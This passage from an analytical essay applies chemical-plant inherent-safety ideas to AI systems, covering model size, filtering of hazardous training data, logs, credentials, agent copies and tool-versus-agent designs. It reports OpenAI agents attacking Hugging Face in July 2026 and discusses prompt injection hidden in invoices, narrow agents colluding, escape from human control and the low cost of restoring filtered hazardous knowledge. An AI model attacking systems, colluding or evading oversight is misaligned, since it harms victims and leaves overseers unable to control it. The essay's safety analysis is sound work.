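At an exponential growth rate of 0.007 per day, the density doubled about every 99 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.007), or 3.3 months. In one of the paper's examples, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched or beat one with 7 billion from September 2023. At that doubling rate, a task that needs 70 billion parameters today would need 7 billion in eleven months.

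The exact rate is uncertain. Xiao and colleagues warn that it depends on the tests and the reference models, and some of the improvement may come from test questions that ended up in training data. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) reports that a family of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which suggests a slower rate of one doubling every four and a half months.

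The direction of the trend is much better supported, and the trend continued after 2024. Using scores that developers reported for 30 open models, Li found that results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a given size. On SimpleQA, which tests only recall, they rose by 0.03 points a month. Both can be true because a fact takes up a fixed amount of space, while a skill is a procedure, and developers can keep finding shorter ways to store it.

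A model's size therefore limits how many facts it can hold, but limits its skills only temporarily. This considerably weakens the comparison with inventory, because many of the things people fear from AI depend mainly on skills. Two of the five tests Xiao and colleagues used measure programming, which is as useful for breaking into a computer as for protecting one. Limiting models to 10 billion parameters would be like limiting factories to a tonne of explosive while the explosive doubled in power every few months.

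At any one time, the smaller of two models in the same family will still usually be less capable. But a company that wants to avoid a particular dangerous skill would do better to test for it directly than to count parameters.

### One document in 14 billion bits

Size limits how many facts a model can hold, but even a small model's limit is high. A model with 7 billion parameters is small by today's standards. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

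Suppose the hazard is a single ten-page document that explains how to make a poison. It might contain 5,000 words, or about 30,000 characters. At 8 bits a character, without compression, that is 240,000 bits, or about one part in 58,000 of what the model can hold. A designer would have to shrink the model to about 120,000 parameters to make the document too large to fit. A model that size would be more than a thousand times smaller than the smallest in Li's study, and too small to hold a conversation or do a job.

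In practice, a small model would probably not retain the document if it appeared only once in the training text, because the rest of the text competes for the same capacity. Li's results on obscure facts and the effect of junk text both suggest this. But this protection is an accident of the training data. The model has more than enough capacity to store the document if a developer, or anyone else with a copy of the parameters, trains the model further on that document alone.

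Reducing inventory makes chemical plants safer partly because the hazardous material is uniform. Any tonne of cyclohexane is as dangerous as any other, so removing nine-tenths of it removes nine-tenths of the fuel. But almost everything a model contains is harmless, and the small hazardous part may remain even in a much smaller model.

### Small models inside agents

There is a fairly good case that a smaller model can still do the job, made mainly by people who want to save money.

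In a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs fast enough to be useful on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. They argue that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do, because its instructions and software confine it to a few repetitive tasks, such as reading a command or filling in a template. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs a thirtieth to a tenth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

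Much of a large model's knowledge goes unused in a given task and, in Kletz's terms, gets a free ride, like the unreacted cyclohexane at Flixborough. A general model used to sort invoices also contains knowledge of the history of bridges and the chemistry of poisons, which the task doesn't require.

Belcak and colleagues examined three open-source agents and estimated what share of their calls to a large model a specialized small one could handle:

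| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work that would still favour a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with agents as managers and engineers | 60% | Design decisions, planning and debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | 40% | Reasoning over several steps, and long conversations |
| Cradle | Operates a computer through its screen | 70% | Changing screens and unfamiliar errors |

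These figures are judgments about the kinds of call each agent makes. They are better read as hypotheses, because Belcak and colleagues did not replace the large models and count how many tasks still succeeded. Their proposed method for switching to small models is easy to test. A company records the agent's calls, groups similar ones, trains a small model on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each group, and compares the results.

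Even if the estimates are right, a share of calls resembles throughput, not inventory. A plant that sends 60% of its production through a small reactor and 40% through a large one still has the large reactor, full of material, on the site. Similarly, an agent that uses a small model for routine calls and a large one for planning keeps all the large model's capabilities and uses them for the decisions where they could do the most damage. The large model runs less often, so there are fewer times when something could go wrong, but the worst that could happen is unchanged. Belcak and colleagues recommend this mixture for tasks that need general reasoning or open conversation.

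A smaller model reduces the hazard only if the large model is removed from the system. That may be possible for an agent that only sorts invoices, because all its calls are routine. Such an agent is almost a narrow tool, and much of its safety may come from its narrow task rather than the size of its model.

### What a smaller model does worse

Shrinking a model, like changing the refrigerant in a refrigerator, can reduce one hazard and increase another. Most obviously, a less capable model makes more mistakes. If the invoice agent can make payments and misreads an amount, the company loses money even though nobody intended harm. A company that chose the small model for its inability to write a persuasive fraudulent letter might have replaced a rare hazard, fraud, with one it faces every day.

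Small models also tend to be worse at recognizing questions they can't answer. Sturb and LawrenceC observe that they invent more answers and decline fewer questions than larger models do. In Li's tests, when Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer a very obscure question correctly, they gave a confident wrong answer 89–97% of the time and declined the rest. But OpenAI's small models, GPT-5 mini and nano, gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases, while the company's larger GPT-4.1 did so in 98–99%. Training evidently matters more than size here, so a developer can reduce this problem without making the model bigger. In some model families, the smaller versions may also be easier to misuse.

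### The comparison under the four-part test

The result depends on whether the hazard is what a model knows or what it can do.

The first hazard is that a model will supply rare and dangerous facts. The quantity is the number of parameters, which a designer can often cut for a routine job, so this case meets the first two conditions but not the third. Li showed that smaller models recall fewer obscure facts, but his questions were about bridges, museums and computer scientists, and none of these studies measured harm. Weaker recall plausibly means less harm, but the document that fits into a 58,000th of a small model is a good reason not to assume so.

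The fourth condition is met only for some systems. Nobody can turn a model with 7 billion parameters into one with 700 billion without training a new model. But a small model can get the missing facts from other sources. Belcak and colleagues cite a model with 7.5 billion parameters that, when connected to a large text database, performed about as well on language modelling as one with 175 billion. A search engine could have a similar effect. Small models also need only a few hours of further training on graphics processors, so a developer can add a new behaviour overnight, which Belcak and colleagues count as an advantage but which is a disadvantage for safety.

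For knowledge, the comparison holds in part if the model has no connection through which it could look things up and its users cannot retrain it. A small model stored permanently in a machine with no network connection meets both conditions. If the same model had a web browser, it could look up what it lacks, and the similarity would be only in the wording.

If the hazard is a skill, the comparison is only verbal in both cases. The number of parameters needed for a given level of skill has been halving every few months, so cutting a model's size by a fixed amount doesn't reduce harm by a fixed amount. A small model can also recover some of the lost skill, without anyone rebuilding it, by calling tools or reasoning longer about each problem. Belcak and colleagues point out that longer reasoning takes much less computation for a small model than for a large one.

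## What else in an AI system can be kept small?

Counting an AI system's hazardous contents may be more useful than counting its parameters, because a small model can still contain hazards, just as a small tank can hold poison. A designer can count at least four kinds: dangerous knowledge, personal or confidential data, credentials for other systems, and running copies of an agent.

### Dangerous knowledge

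In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that had never learned hazardous biology. They removed dangerous documents from the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Their filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then selected which of the rest to drop. Together, the stages added less than 1% to the training computation. A stronger version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the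 text for a final phase.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full test, so they left out questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

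| Training text | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did little or no better than chance when they couldn't compare the answers, and their general scores barely fell. Feakins and colleagues had doubted that such filtering could be complete, but these results suggest that incomplete removal still helps considerably.

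The filter has a serious weakness because a filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models performed well, so an agent with a search engine could recover much of what the filter took out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could read the text directly, so the model might add little. It could add more if the person needs help understanding the text.

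Filtering training data also seems to be better at keeping out knowledge than tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can arise without such documents.

### Finer filters and removable parts

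Dropping whole documents loses harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and replaced medical words with a blank marker. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because developers would want to use the method on much larger models.

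Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to parameters that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. This helps when labels are unreliable, because once the reserved part begins to specialize, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly change that part too.

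*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half the training data had no labels, removing a subject's module left a model as capable in that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With ordinary data filtering, the figure was 85%, because the unlabelled text stayed in the training data.

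The modules also show that removing a hazard can differ only slightly from controlling it. Roland and colleagues could restore a capability to its normal level by turning its module back up from zero to one. A developer that keeps the module on its servers and switches it off for most customers is therefore controlling the hazard, much as a closed valve controls what is in a tank. Deleting the module before publishing the model would remove the hazard.

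Both methods require training a model from the beginning. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead started with finished mixture-of-experts models, moved hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, and then removed those experts. In a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by 48 percentage points, while the score on a general test changed by less than three. After another 250 million tokens of ordinary training, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose from 32% to 43%, compared with a rise from 44% to 78% under the best rival method. However, the procedure reattaches the hazardous experts during this later training and removes them again before release, so the result is better evidence about a developer's own updates than about an attack by someone who has only the published model.

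### How hard is it to put the knowledge back?

Methods that train a finished model to suppress what it knows usually fail after a few hundred steps of training meant to undo them. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, and the models remained substantially resistant throughout. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the suppression methods but did not affect the filtered models.

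In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This multiplied the later training needed to undo the filter by about 20, though that result looks less impressive beside the others.

| Study | Missing knowledge | Parameters | Training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
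| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Medicine | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million tokens |

The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, partly because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with questions about biology. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one, and they chose the training settings that got there fastest. A designer can't use any of these numbers as a general measure of how strong filtering is.

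Dollar cost is a more useful comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses, but restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

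This estimate is for an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That cost would stop many amateurs but probably not a well-funded laboratory. Anyone who has collected the right documents already has most of the information the filter removed, though not a model that can explain it.

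In the four-part test, the hazard is that the model supplies dangerous facts, and the quantity is the amount of dangerous text it learns from. The general scores show that the model can still do its job. The third condition is nearly met. These models weren't trained to refuse, so their low scores don't depend on a safeguard, but answering fewer test questions doesn't necessarily mean causing less harm.

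The fourth condition depends on who has the model's parameters. If the developer keeps them, doesn't let users retrain the model and gives it no search tool, users can restore only what they can supply themselves. The comparison then holds in part. Once the parameters are public, anyone with the right documents can easily undo the cut. On a strict reading, the comparison is then only verbal, although the filter still makes misuse harder.

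### Personal and confidential data

Kletz's slogan, "What you don't have, can't leak", is literally true of data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, makes much the same idea a legal duty. Its data minimization principle requires the personal data an organization uses to be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. Its storage limitation principle forbids the organization from keeping the data in identifiable form longer than that purpose requires. The law covers only personal data, but the reasoning applies equally to trade secrets.

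Agents make this harder because they leave copies of data in places few people check. An agent's memory consists of notes it saves from one task to the next, and its logs may record every instruction, tool call and tool result. A company might protect its invoice database but forget that the agent's logs contain most of the same information.

The amount of data in the logs, like the amount of nitroglycerine in a reactor, equals the rate at which it enters multiplied by the time it stays. If the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day and the logs keep the full text for a year, they hold 73,000 invoices, with names, addresses and bank details. Deleting the text after 30 days cuts this to 6,000. If the logs record only the invoice number, the amount and the outcome, they contain no bank details. The agent's memory can likewise record that a supplier charges in euros without keeping the letter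 that said so.

A shorter log also makes mistakes harder to investigate. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) includes an audit trail among the minimum controls for a company that uses agents. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice, an investigator would need the text of that invoice. One reasonable compromise is to keep full logs for a few weeks and then only a record of what the agent did.

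This stock does well on the four-part test. The hazard is disclosure, the quantity is the number of records, and the agent can often work with fewer. The third condition can be confirmed without an experiment, at least for the number of people affected, because a thief who gets past every safeguard still can't copy more records than the stock contains. But the harm to each person varies. Disclosing one medical file may do more damage than disclosing a thousand business addresses, so a designer should remove the most sensitive data first.

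The comparison holds fully for data the system cannot collect, such as a date of birth that no form requests and no connected database contains. It holds partly for data the company deletes early. Nobody can recover a record once every copy is gone, including the backups, but an administrator can lengthen the retention period in a minute, and the stock will build up again. Deleting a record from the logs also achieves little if the agent can still fetch it from the original database. If the company has trained a model on its invoices, some of the text may remain in the parameters after the files are deleted.

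### Keys and passwords

An agent needs credentials to use other systems. A credential is a secret, such as a password or digital key, that proves its holder has access. Many credentials work until someone cancels them. The alternative is to issue a new one for each task and let it expire soon afterwards, just as a chemical plant can make phosgene on demand instead of storing it.

A rough measure of exposure is the time for which a credential works multiplied by its scope, meaning the number of things it opens:

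exposure = lifetime × scope

A key that opens all 40 of a company's folders for a year has an exposure of 350,400 folder-hours (40 folders × 8,760 hours). A key that opens one folder for six minutes has an exposure of 0.1 folder-hours. By this measure, someone who steals the first key gets about 3.5 million times as much access as someone who steals the second.

That comparison favors the short-lived key, because the company needs a new one for each task. At 200 tasks a day, it issues 73,000 keys a year. Their total exposure is 7,300 folder-hours, only 48 times less than that of the long-lived key. The larger ratio compares how much a thief can obtain from one key, which is closer to what Kletz calls inventory. The smaller ratio compares how much access exists over the year, which is closer to throughput.

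Letting keys expire has a practical advantage over cancelling them by hand, because it works even if nobody notices a theft. Koch and Wellbrock recommend that each agent have its own identity and credentials that the company can revoke, instead of using an employee's identity or a shared account. They cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish their agents' actions from those of people. Such an organization might take months to discover that someone was misusing an agent's key.

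But harm doesn't fall in proportion to a key's lifetime. A thief who acts at once can copy a folder in seconds, so cutting the lifetime from a year to six minutes mainly protects against people who find the key later, for instance in an old log. Narrowing the key's scope helps against both. Short lifetimes also move some of the hazard to the service that issues the keys, because anyone who controls that service can issue a key to anything. Someone who controls the agent may also be able to keep requesting new keys.

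A designer can name the hazard (unauthorized access) and the quantity (exposure), but the other two conditions are harder to meet. A key's expiry date or narrow scope protects a folder only if the folder's software checks the key properly, and an administrator can change either limit in the settings. Shorter lifetimes and narrower scopes are therefore good safeguards, but they aren't inherently safer design. The comparison partly holds for keys the company never issues. Nobody can steal a payment key from a system that doesn't contain one, although someone could add one later without rebuilding anything.

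### Copies running at once

The closest match to a plant's inventory is the number of copies of an agent running at the same time. Each copy can act, and a company can start a thousand almost as easily as one.

Exposure, measured in agent-hours, is the number of copies multiplied by the hours they run. If 1,000 copies run for eight hours, the exposure is 8,000 agent-hours. If the company halves both numbers, so that 500 copies run for four hours, the exposure falls to 2,000 agent-hours, a quarter of what it was, but the number of copies running at any moment falls only by half.

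The company may also get only a quarter of the work done. To keep up its output with fewer copies, it has to finish each task faster, as the nitroglycerine makers did. If 200 invoices arrive each hour and each takes 30 minutes, the company needs 100 copies running. If it improves its software so that an invoice takes 15 minutes, 50 copies are enough. This is minimization as Kletz meant it, but it only halves the agent-hours. Cutting them to a quarter would require removing other waste, such as copies that sit idle or repeat each other's work.

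Even then, harm may not fall to a quarter. In the simplest case, mistakes are independent and each agent-hour carries the same chance of a serious one, say 1 in 10,000. The expected number of serious mistakes then falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a factor of four, but the chance of at least one falls only from 55% to 18%, a factor of about three. If a single serious mistake would ruin the company, the chance of at least one is the relevant figure.

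The copies' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because every copy has the same parameters and so the same weaknesses. An instruction hidden in a common invoice template might fool all 500 copies as easily as all 1,000. One copy may also be enough to cause a large loss. No single litre of cyclohexane could have destroyed the Flixborough works, but one agent with access to a bank account can empty it in a minute, and the loss depends on the balance.

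In other cases, cutting the number of copies might reduce harm more than proportionally. Agents can work together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and a smaller group might not be able to do the same. A time limit might interrupt a long attack, unless the agent saves its notes and the next copy continues from them. Agent-hours measure the opportunity for harm, but how much harm results also depends on what each copy can reach and whether the copies can communicate.

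The number of copies therefore meets the first two conditions where the work allows it, but nobody has shown that harm depends on it in a reliable way, as the cube-root law does for explosives. The fourth condition usually isn't met either. A company that rents computing power can double its agents by editing a number, which a plant can't do with its reactors, and an agent with access to the company's cloud account might be able to do the same. For such a company, the comparison with a plant holds in name only. It holds in part if the agents run on the company's own machines, those machines have room for only 50 copies, and the agents can't rent more.

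## Can narrow tools replace general agents?

The obvious AI counterpart of substitution is to replace a general agent, which can attempt almost any task, with a narrow tool.

### How chemists choose a substitute

A chemist looking for a safer material works through four steps:

1. State the function the material performs.
2. List everything else that could perform it.
3. Compare all the hazards of each alternative, including those in its manufacture and disposal.
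4. Check the new process for problems that the old one didn't have.

The Blue Plains wastewater plant in Washington, DC, used to disinfect with chlorine delivered under pressure in railway tank cars. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it switched to sodium hypochlorite, the chemical in household bleach. The plant needed to kill germs, which ozone and ultraviolet light can also do. A hypochlorite spill forms a puddle instead of a poisonous cloud over a city, although the chemical corrodes metal and skin and loses strength in storage.

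The fourth step still matters, because hypochlorite releases chlorine gas when it mixes with acid. In 2016, at a factory in Atchison, Kansas, a delivery of sulphuric acid went into the hypochlorite tank by mistake, and a cloud of chlorine drifted over the town.

Chemists call it a "regrettable substitution" when a replacement does unexpected harm, as chlorofluorocarbons did in refrigerators. On a smaller scale, manufacturers phased dichloromethane out of brake cleaner because of its effects on the environment, and some replaced it with n-hexane, which damages nerves. This mistake is easy to make when scientists have studied the old substance for decades and the new one hardly at all, because buyers can take the lack of bad results as evidence of safety.

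A substitution can also move a hazard to someone else. N-vinyl formamide is safer to use than acrylamide, a potent nerve poison, but the workers who make it have to handle hydrogen cyanide.

### Sorting invoices in three ways

Suppose the company that receives 200 invoices a day wants each one put into one of twelve expense categories, or set aside if it fits none of them. Stating the function this precisely makes it easier to see that a narrow tool could perform it, because it doesn't include sending email, browsing the web or making payments. If the company had written "deal with the invoices", only a general agent would have seemed good enough.

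The candidates include ordinary code, a fine-tuned classifier (a model that engineers have trained further on the company's past invoices so that it returns a category), and a general agent.

| | Ordinary code | Fine-tuned classifier | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it decides | Compares supplier numbers and keywords with written rules | Uses patterns learned from past invoices | Reads the invoice and plans what to do |
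| What it can produce | A category, or "no match" | A category and a score | Any text, and any call to its tools |
| What an instruction hidden in an invoice could cause | At most a wrong category | At most a wrong category | Misuse of any tool it can call |
| Where it tends to fail | New suppliers and layouts | Unfamiliar invoices, sometimes with a high score | Misreadings, and actions nobody wanted |

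*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. On this scale, the classifier is at most a "router", which chooses between paths a programmer wrote. The general agent is a multi-step agent, which also decides what to do next and whether to continue.

If the agent categorizes 99% of the day's 200 invoices correctly and the classifier 97%, the agent misfiles two and the classifier six. The company accepts four more filing errors a day, and in return no invoice can trigger an email or a payment. It could reduce the errors by first using code to file invoices from regular suppliers whose numbers are on file. If there are 150 of those, the classifier handles only the other 50 and misfiles one or two, or somewhat more if the unfamiliar ones are harder.

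When the company checks the new process, it should look for three problems that could undermine the substitution. The first arises if a general agent receives the invoices that neither the code nor the classifier can place. The agent would then be handling the strangest invoices, which are the ones a fraudster is most likely to have written. Chemical substitution fails in the same way when someone brings the hazardous material back at a later stage. A bookkeeper should handle the unplaced invoices instead.

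The accounting software could be another problem. If it automatically pays everything in the "utilities" category, a wrong label moves money.

Engineers also need to check how the classifier produces its answer. Many classifiers start as general language models, and one that still answers in free text can write other things too. If engineers replace its final layer with one that has only twelve outputs, it can no longer generate text.

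Training the classifier may move a hazard, as with N-vinyl formamide. If the company trains it on a general agent's calls, as Belcak and colleagues propose, the company will face the agent's hazards for a few months before retiring the agent. This is still a large improvement on keeping the agent permanently.

### A tool that only recommends

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in every field, might be a tool rather than an agent. He criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AGI, for assuming that an AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

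Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, shows the best one and leaves the driver to decide. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it along with its likely results and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software, so they could nearly always choose to build a tool.

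Some critics replied that a tool would have to gather data, which is itself a way of acting. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work with the data it had and recommend what else people should collect.

A tool that only proposes plans does the same calculation as an agent that carries them out, so it can still produce a bad plan. In an example from the forum post *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who reads both will reject the first. But this protection depends on a person reading carefully, which makes it a procedural measure, the class that Hendershot ranks as least reliable. It works worst for long, complicated plans, which are the ones people would most want a powerful AI to make.

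Karnofsky's separation of the two steps also makes the tool easy to convert into an agent, because a programmer who can replace "execute" with "report" can change it back just as quickly. In the comments on his original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator said he routinely made this kind of change. He would write a program that answered a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

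### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones. When a new task appears, developers use those development services to build a system for it, so no single agent has to be able to do everything.

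Drexler proposes limiting a system's task, but not necessarily its knowledge. His example is a translation system, which benefits from knowing a great deal about the world but only translates. Filtering dangerous text from the training data and narrowing the task are therefore separate measures. A translation system that has learned some dangerous chemistry cannot order ingredients, but it might reveal what it knows while translating.

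He also distinguishes learning from competence. A developer can train a system through a broad, exploratory process and then release a product that has stopped learning and does only one task.

Drexler acknowledges that a comprehensive set of services would include the service of building dangerous agents. Connected services might also begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also thinks someone will probably build AGI agents anyway unless others actively prevent it.

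### A predictor without goals

Karnofsky removed agency from how software uses a model's output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing it from the model as well. The paper divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the ability to gain and use knowledge). It argues that a system needs all three to escape human control, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most of the danger. A narrow tool has limited intelligence. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" keeps broad intelligence but has no goals and very few affordances, because it only estimates probabilities.

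It has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates how likely Y is, giving each theory T a weight according to how well supported it is:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

Suppose a supplier writes to a company that its bank details have changed, and the company wants to know whether a payment to the new account would reach the supplier. There is a 70% chance that the supplier has changed banks, in which case the payment is 99% likely to arrive. There is a 30% chance that a fraudster has taken over the supplier's email, in which case the payment is 5% likely to arrive. The overall probability that the payment arrives is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 71%. A system that assumed the more likely explanation was true would have given 99%, and the company would probably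 have paid.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer today's AI techniques, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. A team he led then published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. Its main requirement is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers cannot even choose between saved versions of the model by comparing their errors after deployment. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is then extremely small under stated conditions, but this conclusion depends heavily on those conditions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses, among other objections, the possibility that training might pass through dangerous predictors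 on the way to an honest one.

Some predictions also change what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas the bank may survive if the system announces that it is sound. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the prediction had no influence. The design in the 2026 paper relies mainly on a guardrail, with a preference for the safer forecast when several would come true. This guardrail is an add-on safeguard, so the design doesn't rely on substitution alone.

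Like Karnofsky's tool, the predictor can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have other software carry out the answers. They propose using another copy of the predictor to block requests that seem too risky.

Another proposal is to use Scientist AI's predictor to supervise ordinary agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and separate software allows the installation only if the forecast stays within preset limits. The agent is still there, so the predictor is an added safeguard, like a gas detector that closes a valve. Scientist AI therefore counts as substitution only when it replaces the agent.

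### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues ask for less. They would accept many kinds of agent but not fully autonomous ones, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They reviewed products and earlier research with 14 values in mind, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control.

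The best argument for narrow tools is that preventing a model from writing and running new code keeps its list of possible actions finite. If a model can only choose among functions that a developer wrote, the developer knows what those functions are and can, for instance, leave out any that communicate with outsiders. A model that writes and runs new code can add functions that nobody foresaw.

Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to accept. They themselves say that efficiency and helpfulness can increase with autonomy, and a programming agent is much less useful if it can't run the code it writes. They also rely on a reasoned review and don't measure how often systems at each level of autonomy caused harm.

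### Why tools turn back into agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose out to agents for two reasons.

Speed is one reason to remove human approval. When a process has several steps, the time taken by the other steps limits how much speeding up one of them can help, a principle known as Amdahl's law. Suppose software takes 5 seconds to propose what to do with an invoice and a person takes 20 seconds to approve it. Making the software instantaneous cuts the total from 25 seconds to 20, so the work goes 1.25 times as fast. Removing the person instead cuts the total to 5 seconds, which is five times as fast. As the software gets faster, the person's approval takes up a larger share of the total time.

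People may also stop adding much to what a tool can do alone. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which humans play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games.

The other reason is that agency helps a system learn. A system that can choose its next experiment, or decide which examples to spend more computation on, needs less data than one that can't. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer.

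The proof that an agent is "at least as good" as a tool concerns only performance. A plant with a large tank can do anything that a plant with a small tank can, by leaving the large one nearly empty, but Kletz would not have considered that a reason to build the large tank. The agent and the tool are also likely to perform equally well when the job is to choose one of twelve categories. Drexler's separation of training from use answers part of the argument about learning, because a company can use an agent to develop a classifier without using the agent to process its invoices. Gwern's warning that developing a safe tool might require a dangerous AI still applies to whoever runs the development.

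Events have favoured Gwern on the commercial pressure. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of future AI, but by June 2025 OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents, as TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported. Karnofsky had considered that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that people that reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, so security measures were needed to stop them. He may be right, but protection would then depend on policing developers rather than on the design of the AI.

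The pressure to let AI systems act without human approval varies greatly between jobs. A trading firm may lose money in the seconds a person takes to approve a decision, while a company with 30 days to pay an invoice loses almost nothing by waiting.

Connecting narrow tools can also create an agent. Suppose a company has four tools, one each for reading invoices, looking up suppliers, writing emails and making payments. If ordinary code calls them in a fixed order, they remain four tools, and a programmer can list everything the system does. If a language model decides which tool to call next, the company has built an agent. Over ten steps, the model can choose among 4^10, or about a million, different sequences, and nobody will have tested most of them. Connecting many tools also makes the system more complex.

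The factory at Atchison could safely store hypochlorite and sulphuric acid separately, but mixing them produced chlorine, the gas that hypochlorite is used to avoid. Narrow AI tools could also create a hazard when combined. Drexler allows for a service that coordinates other services behind a single interface, and says it could reproduce the behaviour people expected from a well-behaved AGI agent. Checking each tool separately would therefore miss hazards that come from their combination. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow agents might collude even without a coordinator.

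### Where narrow systems keep up

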